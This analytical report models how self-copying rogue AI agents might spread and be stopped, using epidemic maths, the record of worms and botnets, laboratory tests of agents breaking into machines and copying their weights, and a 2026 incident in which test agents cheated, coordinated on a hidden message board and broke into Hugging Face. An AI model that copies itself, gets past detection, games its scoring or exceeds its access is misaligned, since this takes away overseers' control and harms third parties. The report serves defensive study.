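Defenders of the Oregon network who set their cleaning rate by the average number of connections per machine would clean about 13 times too slowly. The derivation assumes that one neighbour's infection is independent of another's. The rule is still safe without that assumption, because the exact threshold is never lower than 1/λ₁. Cleaning faster than the rule requires will end the infection, and somewhat slower cleaning might too.

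*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) showed that the network affects the threshold only through the eigenvalue λ₁ in a wide range of models, not just SIS, including SIR and models with temporary immunity. For SIR, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie (2006) proved in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that an outbreak with few initial infections stays small if the cure rate exceeds λ₁ times the infection rate.

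The best machines to protect are therefore the ones whose removal from the network would lower λ₁ most. These are often the hubs, but in one of Chakrabarti and colleagues' examples the best choice is a machine with few connections that links two tightly connected groups. For escaped agents, the equivalent might be an account or server that gives access to many others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that a few agents did most of the spreading, which suggests that finding those agents early could help defenders a lot.

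### When the program can find new weaknesses

All these models treat a patched machine as safe, at least from that infection. This was a reasonable assumption for earlier worms, because each carried a fixed set of attacks. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a contained test worm that uses an open-weight model to work out an attack on each machine it reaches. Using public security advisories, it exploited three flaws published after its model's training data ended. Patching one flaw would not stop such a worm if the machine had another it could exploit.

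In a model, this means that immunity expires. Let L be the average time a machine stays infected and D the average time for which a cleaned and patched machine stays safe before the attacker finds another way in. If R is above 1 and owners protect only the machines they clean, the infected share settles at

(1 − 1/R) × L/(L + D)

With R = 4 and L = 10 days, the infected share is 7.5% when a patch protects for 90 days on average, 19% when it protects for 30 days and 37.5% when it protects for 10. The share is zero if protection lasts forever, as in SIR, and 75% if it lasts no time, as in SIS. An attacker that finds flaws faster therefore turns outbreaks that would end into permanent ones, even if it spreads no faster from one vulnerable machine to the next. A steady supply of new, unprotected devices has a similar effect.

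Owners can do better by patching clean machines as well. If W is the average time a machine waits for its next patch after the attacker finds a way in, the vulnerable share is W/(W + D) when infections are rare. The infection dies out if this is below 1/R, which means

W < D/(R − 1)

Patching alone can end an outbreak only if it meets this condition. L matters because R = h × L. The table holds h at 0.4 infections per day and shows how quickly owners would have to patch on average.

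| Average time infected | R | Patch lasts 90 days | Patch lasts 9 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days | 2 | within 90 days | within 9 days |
| 10 days | 4 | within 30 days | within 3 days |
| 100 days | 40 | within 2.3 days | within 5.5 hours |
| Forever | No limit | Impossible | Impossible |

Faster patching and faster cleaning can substitute for each other within limits. If the attacker becomes ten times better at finding flaws, the time allowed for patching falls to a tenth, but better cleaning can restore most of it. Ten-day infections with nine days of protection allow slightly more time for patching than 100-day infections with 90 days of protection. If the attacker also learns to stay hidden, owners may have to patch within hours. The strong conclusion that somebody must go after the attacker then becomes much more plausible, although this could still mean that millions of owners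 check their own machines.

The formula averages over machines that become vulnerable at different times. Real flaws are often in widely shared software, so many machines become vulnerable together. If every machine were vulnerable for the same three days and then safe for nine, an outbreak with R = 4 and ten-day infections would grow 2.5-fold in the three days and shrink back to its original size in the nine. The long-run threshold is the same, but the peaks are higher, and a fast worm could infect most of the machines in one vulnerable period.

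Attackers also compete for machines. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023), a study by Griffioen and Doerr, found that variants of Mirai targeted many of the same addresses. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) puts the number of variants in that study at 39. Competition can eliminate one program without helping the defenders. Suppose two programs spread as in the SIS model, one with R = 4 and one with R = 5, and a machine can hold only one of them. The stronger program settles on 80% of the machines. This leaves 20% open to the weaker one, which dies out because its effective reproduction number is only 0.8. The infected share is now 80%, compared with 75% if the weaker program had spread alone. A rival that evicts a rogue AI's copies therefore adds to the AI's losses but leaves the machines' owners no better off.

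### Endemic equilibrium or runaway growth

None of these models can produce runaway growth while the pool of machines is fixed, because the infected share cannot exceed 100%. Expiring immunity only raises the endemic level. If new vulnerable machines appear at a constant rate, the number of infected machines also levels off, as a population of agents does when people launch them at a steady rate.

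The number of infected machines can grow exponentially if the supply of vulnerable machines rises with it, as it could if the program used hijacked machines to search for flaws. Suppose the search on each infected machine exposes one more machine every five days, 60% of exposed machines become infected before their owners patch them, and an infection lasts ten days. Each infected machine then infects 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2 others, and the number infected doubles about every 35 days. It follows the growth equation again, with no endemic level until the program reaches its ceiling. Owners could stop the growth by patching fast enough to bring the 60% below 50%, or by cleaning infected machines within 8.3 days instead of ten.

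Whether an AI-driven worm could keep such a process going depends on how quickly the easy flaws run out. One flaw in a common program can expose millions of machines at once, which favours the attacker. But flaws get harder to find as owners fix the simple ones, and defenders can run the same search for flaws on their own systems first. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses for defenders. Their experiments can't show which effect is larger, because the researchers planted the weaknesses in the 33 machines on their test network.

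A rogue AI would also get less from most hijacked machines than the infection count suggests. In the design that Guan and colleagues tested, a small device extends the worm's reach but cannot run the model, so it sends its questions to a hijacked machine with a suitable graphics processor. An infection could therefore be endemic on millions of cameras and routers while the number of running copies of the model stayed small, and cleaning the relatively few machines with powerful processors would do far more to stop it than cleaning the rest.

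## The record of worms and botnets

Outbreaks of computer worms have provided something close to a field test of epidemic models. Worms have caused large outbreaks since November 1988, when 99 lines of code released by Robert Morris brought computers across the United States to a halt. In several later outbreaks, researchers counted the infected machines while owners, internet providers and police tried different responses.

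### Growth and saturation

The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server software. A security company published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft issued a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and spread slowly, because every copy generated the same list of addresses and so mostly attacked machines that other copies had already tried. On 19 July a new version gave each copy a different list. Moore, Shannon and Brown found in *Code-Red* that this version infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, reaching a rate of 2,000 a minute.

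The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight, so the first outbreak ended while there were still machines left to infect. It was also programmed to restart on 1 August, and by the end of that day it had infected about 275,000 machines, almost all of those that were vulnerable. The total was probably lower than in July because some owners had installed the patch in the meantime.

The Slammer worm took only minutes to spread on 25 January 2003. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each machine it tried, but a copy of Slammer fitted into a single packet of data, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy becomes 75,000 in a little over two minutes.

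*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Its growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had filled so many connections, but it still infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many networks began filtering out its traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. The paper also warns that a worm that stopped sending traffic after ten minutes might have stayed on many of those machines without anyone identifying it.

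The password-guessing malware Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016 and infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, according to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* by Antonakakis, April and colleagues. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, then jumped to 600,000 at the end of November, after a new variant added an attack on home routers. By the end of February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000.

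The September plateau fits the SIS model, because rebooting a device clears Mirai but leaves the weak password in place. The November jump also fits, because the router attack opened up a new pool of vulnerable machines.

| Program | Early doubling time | Infected machines | What limited growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | Bandwidth, then a lack of vulnerable machines |
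| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | 359,000 | Its programmed stop; a lack of vulnerable machines in August |
| Mirai (2016) | About 75 minutes | 200,000–300,000, with a peak of 600,000 | Probably reboots and the supply of devices with guessable passwords |

Reports in 2025 put Kimwolf, a botnet of Android devices, at over 1.8 million machines, which would be three times Mirai's peak. The comparison holds only if Kimwolf's figure, like Mirai's, counts devices active at about the same time. Researchers usually see internet addresses, and one machine can use many addresses over time. In the first half of August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw Code Red at two million addresses, but at no more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai at 55.4 million addresses over seven months, and estimated its size from the number of machines active each hour instead.

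### How slowly owners patch

Owners could have prevented much of this by installing available patches. Code Red's fast version appeared 23 days after the patch. Six months before Slammer appeared, a researcher had discovered the flaw it used, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public.

After the July outbreak of Code Red, Moore and colleagues checked a random 10,000 of the 359,000 infected machines each day. In the last week of July, the share that were patched rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite unprecedented news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. The share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. By mid-August it was 66% in Britain, 60% in the United States and 13% in China, and the researchers blamed poor communication with countries where English is not the main language.

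With 64% of machines patched, an outbreak dies out only if its reproduction number is below about 2.8. The true share may have been lower, because the survey covered only machines that had already caught the worm, and their owners had more reason than most to patch.

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had recently patched. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. The worm also switched off Windows updates and popular anti-virus programs and blocked access to security websites, so an infected machine could no longer repair itself automatically.

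The patch also stopped being enough on 29 December 2008, about five weeks after the worm first appeared, when its creators released a version that could spread in two new ways, through USB memory sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. Owners who had installed the patch on time were again at risk, as in the epidemic models where immunity expires.

### A worm without an owner

Conficker's later history is the best evidence of what happens when defenders defeat the people behind a worm but leave the infected machines to their owners. Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web domains for instructions. The attackers could regain control by registering just one of these domains, so defenders had to block or register all 250. In early 2009 Microsoft, domain registries, anti-virus companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group to do this.

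The group mostly succeeded. It made two small errors in March 2009, which let the attackers update part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 domains a day and could pass updates directly between infected machines. Even so, the attackers soon lost control of the botnet and abandoned it. The defenders' servers logged the infected machines that kept contacting them, and Asghari and colleagues used the logs from 2009 to 2014 to measure how quickly owners cleaned their machines.

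Six years after the Conficker outbreak, nearly a million machines were still infected. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year, halving about every year and a half. At that rate, a machine stays infected for about two years on average, so the infection can persist even if each machine passes it on only once in that time. The security company DomainTools reported more than 700,000 infected addresses still calling in nearly seven years after Conficker appeared.

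Several countries had set up national centres that told owners about infections and helped them clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no visible effect on the speed of cleaning. Countries' technological development and use of unlicensed software explained much more. Cleaning even seemed slower than the replacement of Windows XP computers, so many infections may have ended only when somebody threw the computer away. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm that nobody controlled was not worth the cost of contacting customers.

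Conficker did little direct damage in these years, but the machines it infected remained vulnerable to other attackers. The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of them also carried Gameover Zeus, another botnet program.

### Quarantine by an internet provider

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested a more forceful response with a European internet provider that had several million customers and received daily reports of Mirai infections on its network. The provider quarantined affected customers, limiting them to 41 approved sites and redirecting their browsers to cleaning instructions. Customers could leave by filling in a form saying how they had fixed the problem or by asking staff for help, and the provider released everyone else after 30 days.

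From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned newly reported customers to quarantine, an email with advice, or a control group that received no notice for 14 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Emails made no measurable difference. Quarantine did, but the groups were so small that the gap between 92% and 74% cleaned is about three customers still infected versus eleven. The researchers counted a customer as still infected if the device showed up again in the following three weeks, so devices that were clean for only a few days don't count as cleaned.

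Quarantine counts as removal because it stops the infected machine from spreading copies, even though nobody pursues the attacker. It shortened the median infection from 66 hours to 26. If it shortens the average infection by the same proportion, it cuts the reproduction number by about 60%. That would end an outbreak with a reproduction number of up to 2.5 if the provider could find every infected machine. But the reports the provider relied on covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' most sensitive source recorded each day.

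Most devices in the control group also became clean, though their owners received no notice. Mirai does not survive a loss of power, and about 37% of the infections in this group disappeared from the data within an hour. On the provider's network for business customers, who probably switch their devices off less often, only 58% of devices were clean after 14 days, and the median infection lasted 198 hours. A program that survived reboots would lose far fewer machines this way.

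In the laboratory, vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within minutes, but only five of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment were infected again in the next five months. Çetin and colleagues looked at several explanations for this low rate and found none satisfactory. Customers' understanding of the problem was not the reason, since many had run anti-virus software on a PC when the infected device was something else, such as a camera.

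The same approach could reach most of Mirai's victims, because more than 87% of infected addresses belonged to consumer broadband networks. The main obstacle is that the internet provider pays for the quarantine and the calls from annoyed customers, while the benefits go mostly to the targets of the botnet's attacks.

Antonakakis and colleagues inferred from the size of the drops in infections that some network operators had acted anyway, though they had no direct evidence of it. Between September 2016 and February 2017, infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, and three networks together accounted for about 30% of Mirai's total decline.

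### Takedowns and rebounds

Police and security companies usually attack a botnet through its control servers. This works quickly, but the machines stay infected, and whoever regains contact with them regains the botnet. Gameover Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had about 200,000 machines at its peak. They could pass commands to one another, so there was no single server to seize. An international operation cut its owners off from the machines in June 2014. Within weeks, criminals were spreading a modified version, and Asghari and colleagues describe the operation as a tug of war rather than a definitive takedown.

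Emotet, which spread through email attachments, took longer to return. In January 2021 police in several countries took over its servers, and in April they used its own update system to delete it from infected machines. It was spreading again in November, about ten months after the takedown. Criminals had reinstalled it on machines that another botnet already controlled.

The botnet Mozi, which infected routers and video recorders, came back from a shutdown without its operators. Like Gameover Zeus, it had no central server. In late 2023 either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that shut the program down on infected devices. Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day (*MoZombie*). Earlier studies had found between 10,000 and 20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022, so if the counting methods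 are comparable, the shutdown may have made little lasting difference to Mozi's size.

Mozi illustrates why a single raid is weak in the growth models. The update removed running copies but did not change how easily the remaining ones could infect a device, and the flaws they exploit are years old. Mohammed and colleagues identified a group of unusually durable devices that hold the network together. Removing these would probably damage Mozi more than removing the same number at random, just as protecting hubs works better than protecting random nodes in the epidemic models.

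A botnet can also survive a takedown if it has several owners. After Mirai's source code became public in September 2016, Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate groups of control servers, so seizing any one group would have left the others running. Police arrested a suspected Mirai operator in February 2017, but Çetin and colleagues were still tracking infections in April 2018.

Of these efforts, the Conficker Working Group's kept attackers out the longest, and it was the only one that had to be repeated every day. The defenders kept control of the channel the attackers used to give orders, which was enough because the infected machines could do little without orders. They did not much change the number of units or the growth rate in the growth equation.

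### What the people behind the programs supplied

Cutting the machines off from a distant operator would do much less against a rogue AI, because each running copy could decide for itself what to do. Defenders would have to find and clean the machines, and the Conficker Working Group considered its inability to do that its greatest failure.

People also made the improvements that let these programs spread further. They corrected Code Red's list of addresses, enabled Conficker to spread by memory stick and gave Mirai its attack on routers. Mozi, which nobody maintains, still relies on the same old flaws and has stayed at a low level. An AI agent that could find new flaws would do this work itself. Mirai's first plateau lasted about two months, until the router attack doubled its size. An attacker that developed new attacks faster would spend less time on each plateau.

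The profits also went to people. In April 2009 Conficker installed a fake anti-virus program, which nearly a million people bought for $50 to $100 each. Police later arrested several members of the ring behind the fraud, which had taken in $72 million. The worm had no code for turning this money into servers or more copies of itself, so the growth of past botnets doesn't show how fast an agent that reinvests its income would grow.

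These programs were tiny, an advantage that an AI agent would lack. Slammer could double in seconds because each copy took up 404 bytes, including its addressing information. The weights of a capable model take up many gigabytes, and in the laboratory tests by Air and colleagues each copy took at least half an hour to make. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most Mirai devices sent probes at less than 250 bytes per second. Such devices could help a rogue AI disguise its traffic or attack websites, but they could not run its model.

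## Laboratory tests of AI agents that copy themselves

Since about the start of 2025, researchers have tested how well AI models can move their weights to a new machine and get them running there. The results help estimate two parts of the growth equation, the chance of success p and the length of a round. They give almost no information about the loss rate μ, because the tests had no defenders hunting for copies.

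### The parts of the task

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in April 2025, divides self-copying into four abilities. A model has to obtain its own weights, get a copy running on a new machine, acquire the money or compute to keep it running, and stay on that machine without coming back under human control. The 20 groups of tasks range from sending a bitcoin payment to building a control system for a network of machines.

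The strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine when only the hardest versions counted. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts scores about 50%. This measure is appropriate for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates what a model can do when a failed attempt has consequences.

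Models were good at using cloud providers' websites, renting machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at faking an identity check, and they struggled to set up agents that kept running or to steal weights from behind realistic defences. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Some failures had little to do with ability, as when a few models claimed to have finished work they had not started and others refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

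A model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but AISI does not claim that a model that can do them all can also replicate itself. If a model completes each of five steps 80% of the time, it completes all five in a row only about a third of the time. AISI later tracked a simplified form of self-replication in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Air and colleagues cite that report for a rise in the success rate from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

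Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai did test the steps together, but on machines that were already open to the model. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, they told two open-weight models to copy themselves, in ten trials each. One model produced a working copy in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. When files were missing or software conflicted, the models fixed the problem themselves. Later work by Pan and colleagues, summarised by Air and colleagues, reached 70% with a model less than half the size. By early 2025, open-weight models could often copy themselves when told to, on machines already open to them.

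### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research also required the agent to break into the new machine. In each run, they gave an agent a single prompt and a vulnerable server, and they counted the run as a success only if a copied model answered requests on the new machine.

| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
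| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Not stated | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Not stated | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The column that leaves out refusals is the better guide to how a rogue AI would perform, since it would not refuse the task, while the other column better reflects misuse of a commercial model with its safety training intact. The difference hardly matters for open-weight models, because anyone can train the refusals away. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that nearly any method found online for removing safeguards works.

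The samples are small, but the jump from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and from 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

The jump over the year came from better system administration, meaning moving large files, installing software and working out why it doesn't run. Hacking skill doesn't explain it, because Opus 4 already broke into the server in every run. Opus 4 copied the weights in only eight of 36 runs, while Opus 4.5 copied them in 32 of 37 and ended up with a working model in six. Developers want coding agents to be good at system administration, so they would find it hard to hold this ability back while improving the rest. Hacking skill would matter more against better-defended servers.

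A copy also has to be able to copy itself. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine after a successful copy, then launched the next attack from it themselves, on a new server. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 19% against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The agent gained full control of the second and third servers in about 95% of runs, compared with 64% for the first. The success rate fell because more runs failed afterwards, when the agent handed the copying over to a second agent. Air and colleagues attribute most of these failures to lost context and transfers that ran out of time.

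Air and colleagues also ran one chain on ordinary rented machines. Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, breaking into each new machine in a different way. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. A single chain shows that this can happen, but not how often it would.

Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto and partner institutions built a worm and tested it on a more varied network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor. They released it 15 times, for seven days each time. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and put working copies of its software on 20.4, with copies of copies reaching as far as the seventh generation. The 23.1 machines are 70%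 of the network. The paper describes them as 73.8% of the network, but that figure is their share of the 31.3 machines whose flaws the worm had correctly identified.

Single attempts were much less reliable than these totals suggest. The worm identified the planted flaw in 82% of attempts and gained full control in 44%. The totals were higher because copies on other machines could keep attacking a difficult target until one succeeded. At a 44% success rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. Failed attempts did not hurt the worm because nobody was watching, but on a real company's network each one would give someone another chance to notice it.

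The count of infected machines is also much larger than the number of running models. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have graphics processors, and in the main experiments a shared pool of processors did the computing for all the copies. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the spread look faster than it would be. In a separate test, the worm installed and started its model on a real graphics processor in 22 of 32 attempts.

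Several times, the worm's agents changed their own code after a failed attempt. The researchers therefore stopped trusting the agents' logs and checked every machine independently, which makes their totals more credible. If later copies inherited such changes, the worm would have the variation that Cadotte's comparison with antibiotic resistance depends on.

### Small models on cheap devices

Servers with graphics processors are relatively few, and their owners have reasons to protect them. Household devices are plentiful and badly protected but have very little computing power. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested for Anthropic whether a model could run on household devices.

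The researchers split the work into separate experiments. In one, a model with nine billion weights tried to get a model running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. In another, the researchers spread a 26-billion-weight model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. That is about a thousand words an hour.

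The third experiment covered the whole sequence on eight simulated Android devices, each with a way in that the researchers had left open. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server throughout. On each device it reached, it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model that could not have done the same work. In the growth equation, this is a constant supply of new machines from one capable attacker, because the installed models did not add machines themselves, and shutting down the server would have ended the spread.

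No other open-weight model in that test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The models that could do the whole job were too big for the devices, and models closer to the right size made mistakes when combining the steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to close this gap soon.

Qwen3.6-27B is also a small model, but it completed a chain of three copies in the Palisade test. Much of the difference probably comes from the software around the model. Air and colleagues had one agent break in and a second, with a fresh working memory, do the copying. Guan and colleagues' software gave more help, with stored notes on each target, ready-made tools for fiddly steps, and a library of advice that it supplied when relevant. They argue that a small model reasons well enough but lacks knowledge, and that good software can make up most of the shortfall. A small model may therefore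 fail a test only because its software was poor. People wrote the software in both experiments, but they had to write it only once because each copy took it along.

The Anthropic experiments include a modest example of copies improving without human help. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that when the nine-billion-weight model left notes for its successors on what had gone wrong, its success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. The weights did not change, so the notes could not make the model better at reasoning, but they could stop it from repeating mistakes on the same kind of device. This could help a population running on millions of similar devices, which would meet the same problems repeatedly.

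Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote the main study of Mirai, doubts that this amounts to self-replication. He told Engadget that the break-in was trivial and that a worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, whereas the test spread one model over several devices. He expects a real AI botnet to install a small program on most devices and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, such a botnet would be easier to fight than a swarm of independent copies, because defenders could concentrate on the machines that run a model.

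### How fast the copies would double

If each success adds one copy and no copies are lost, the population in the growth equation multiplies by 1 + p each round, so

doubling time = length of a round ÷ log₂(1 + p)

The table applies this to the tests by Air and colleagues and by Zhou and Freeman. For the worm built by Guan and colleagues, it instead spreads the growth from one infected machine to about 21 evenly over the week. The papers do not include these calculations.

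| Test | Time per attempt | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air and colleagues, servers with graphics processors | About 54 minutes | 2.2 hours if 33% of attempts succeed, 11 hours if 6% do |
| Guan and colleagues, network of 33 machines | Varied | 38 hours |
| Zhou and Freeman, nine-billion-weight model on cheap devices | 28–51 hours | 2.2–4 days at 45% success, 1.3–2.4 days at 84% |
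| Zhou and Freeman, 26-billion-weight model on groups of 15 TV boxes | 71–150 hours | 3–6 days if every attempt succeeds |

Anthropic estimated the times for cheap devices from the boxes' measured speed and the amount of text a model must produce to set up another model. The estimates exclude the time needed to find a device, break into it and send the weights. Zhou and Freeman refer to a doubling time of days.

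The 53-minute doubling time in Palisade's simulator depends on almost every copying attempt succeeding. If only 6% succeeded, as happened with the third server, in 12 hours one copy would become about two instead of 13,000.

Agents that copy themselves slowly could still infect two million devices in six to twelve weeks, provided that no copies are lost and vulnerable devices do not run short. Reaching two million from a single copy takes about 21 doublings, at 2.2 to 4 days each. Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting that many devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 years of agents' working time, but the agents would share that work, and there would be more of them every day.

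The proviso about losses matters much more when copying is slow. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days to detect an intruder on a company's server. A copy that makes an attempt every hour would have made more than 200 attempts by then, so defenders working at that speed would hardly affect its growth. A copy on a TV box might need two days for one attempt, and the box's owner could easily unplug it in that time.

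Mirai infections give a rough idea of how quickly devices drop out. In the experiment by Çetin and colleagues, half of the infections were gone after 66 hours when owners received no notice, and after 26 hours when the internet provider used quarantine. If AI copies on cheap devices dropped out at the same steady rates, the population would change as follows in each round.

| Length of a round | Success rate | No notice to owners | Quarantine |
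| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 hours | 45% | +20% | −8% |
| 28 hours | 84% | +59% | +31% |
| 51 hours | 45% | +4% | −29% |
| 51 hours | 84% | +43% | +10% |

Quarantine turns growth into decline at the lower success rate but not at the higher one. The calculation favours the AI by assuming that one device can hold a copy and that every step except the set-up always works. It favours the defenders by assuming that the provider finds every infected device and that the copies, like Mirai, do not survive a reboot. Ordinary removal seems most likely to work on cheap hardware, and Anthropic recommends quarantine by internet providers, among other measures.

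The 26-billion-weight model would be even more fragile. It needs 15 boxes at once, and if boxes dropped out as Mirai infections did, there would be only about a 1% chance that all 15 were still running after 28 hours. The model would have to constantly replace lost boxes while trying to set up the next group.

### What would slow or speed the copies outside the laboratory

In every test the attacker knew roughly where to look. The prompt from Air and colleagues named the target server, and Guan and colleagues ran their worm on a closed network where all 33 machines had at least one planted flaw. On the internet an agent would first have to find a suitable machine, which Air and colleagues expect to be the main bottleneck. It would have to do this in every round of copying, so if the search took a week, the doubling time would be at least a week, even if the copying took an hour and never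 failed.

The defences were also weaker than real ones. Air and colleagues left out firewalls, limits on repeated requests and intrusion detection, and each of their servers stored a password that real websites rarely expose. The devices in the Anthropic test were unsecured. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic did not demonstrate copying through commercial data centres, where the most useful hardware is. Bailey told Engadget that even misbehaving agents would struggle against hardened devices, and that the right response is largely what security staff have long recommended, such as patching, isolation and good passwords. He also thinks AI will mostly take over work that people already do when they build botnets. He may be right about the kinds of attack, but that work includes adapting malware to each new type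 of device, which has limited how fast past botnets could reach new machines.

Large file transfers might reveal that an agent is copying itself. Qwen3.5-122B and its software take up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues list such transfers, along with unusual use of graphics processors, among the signals defenders could look for. But companies that work with AI routinely move files of that size, and the agents did not always use the same method. Some downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it. A home TV box often receives several gigabytes of video but has little reason to send that much out.

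All the models also had instructions to spread, and current models rarely try to without some prompting. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. They also cite experiments in which models did try under particular pressures, including one where more than half of the models tested attempted to copy themselves when their work was under strain and they had access to a suitable group of machines. A model's own tendency to spread makes little difference once someone has released it with orders to do so, and Air and colleagues consider deliberate release a threat in its own right.

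For these reasons, the doubling times are best read as upper limits on speed for the models and software tested, not for later models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the newest models in the Palisade tests, and developers have since released stronger ones. None of the three teams tuned a model for the task, and Guan and colleagues deliberately avoided improvements that would have helped their worm hide. The calculations also assume one attempt at a time, but an agent on a powerful server could attack several machines at once, which would raise κ.

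Zhou and Freeman write that a replicator without a central point would be challenging to shut down, and Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving copies could take back machines that defenders had cleaned. Both claims are plausible, and they matter most for removal, but nobody has yet tested them by having a team of defenders try to clean a network while the copies are spreading. Such a test would give a first estimate of μ, and it could use the test network that Guan and colleagues plan to release.

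## Incidents of 2026: what agents gained and what ended it

The laboratory tests left out defenders and bystanders, but several agents encountered both in 2026, when they reached real companies' systems during training or testing. These incidents bear on the first step of the argument, that an agent can reinvest what it gains. Agents gained passwords, accounts, data and processing power, but there is no evidence in any of the cases below that they used these to start more running copies outside their operator's control.

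### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI started a large round of tests with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software, and launched tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards switched off. Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that roughly 30–40% of the exercises were impossible. Agents stuck on one of these looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave each other messages on an internal service. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

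The agents wanted Hugging Face's data, not money or computers. They had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They hoped the data would reveal how the scorer worked. No such check existed, so they could have passed by submitting their answers.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and copied four of the company's private code repositories. They also collected passwords for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from running code on one worker to administrator-level control in several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They relayed traffic through a customer's rented workspace at Modal, a cloud company, and stored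 files in an account at another company.

In Wijk and colleagues' data, 53 agents had posted on the board three hours after the first message, and 76 had after six hours. Many more joined when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. On 11 July, the share of active agents on the board who were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Crawley and Tanaka count recruiting a running AI system as adding a unit, so in their terms the attack grew. But all the recruits came from a pool that OpenAI supplied and paid for, and the agents could not refill it.

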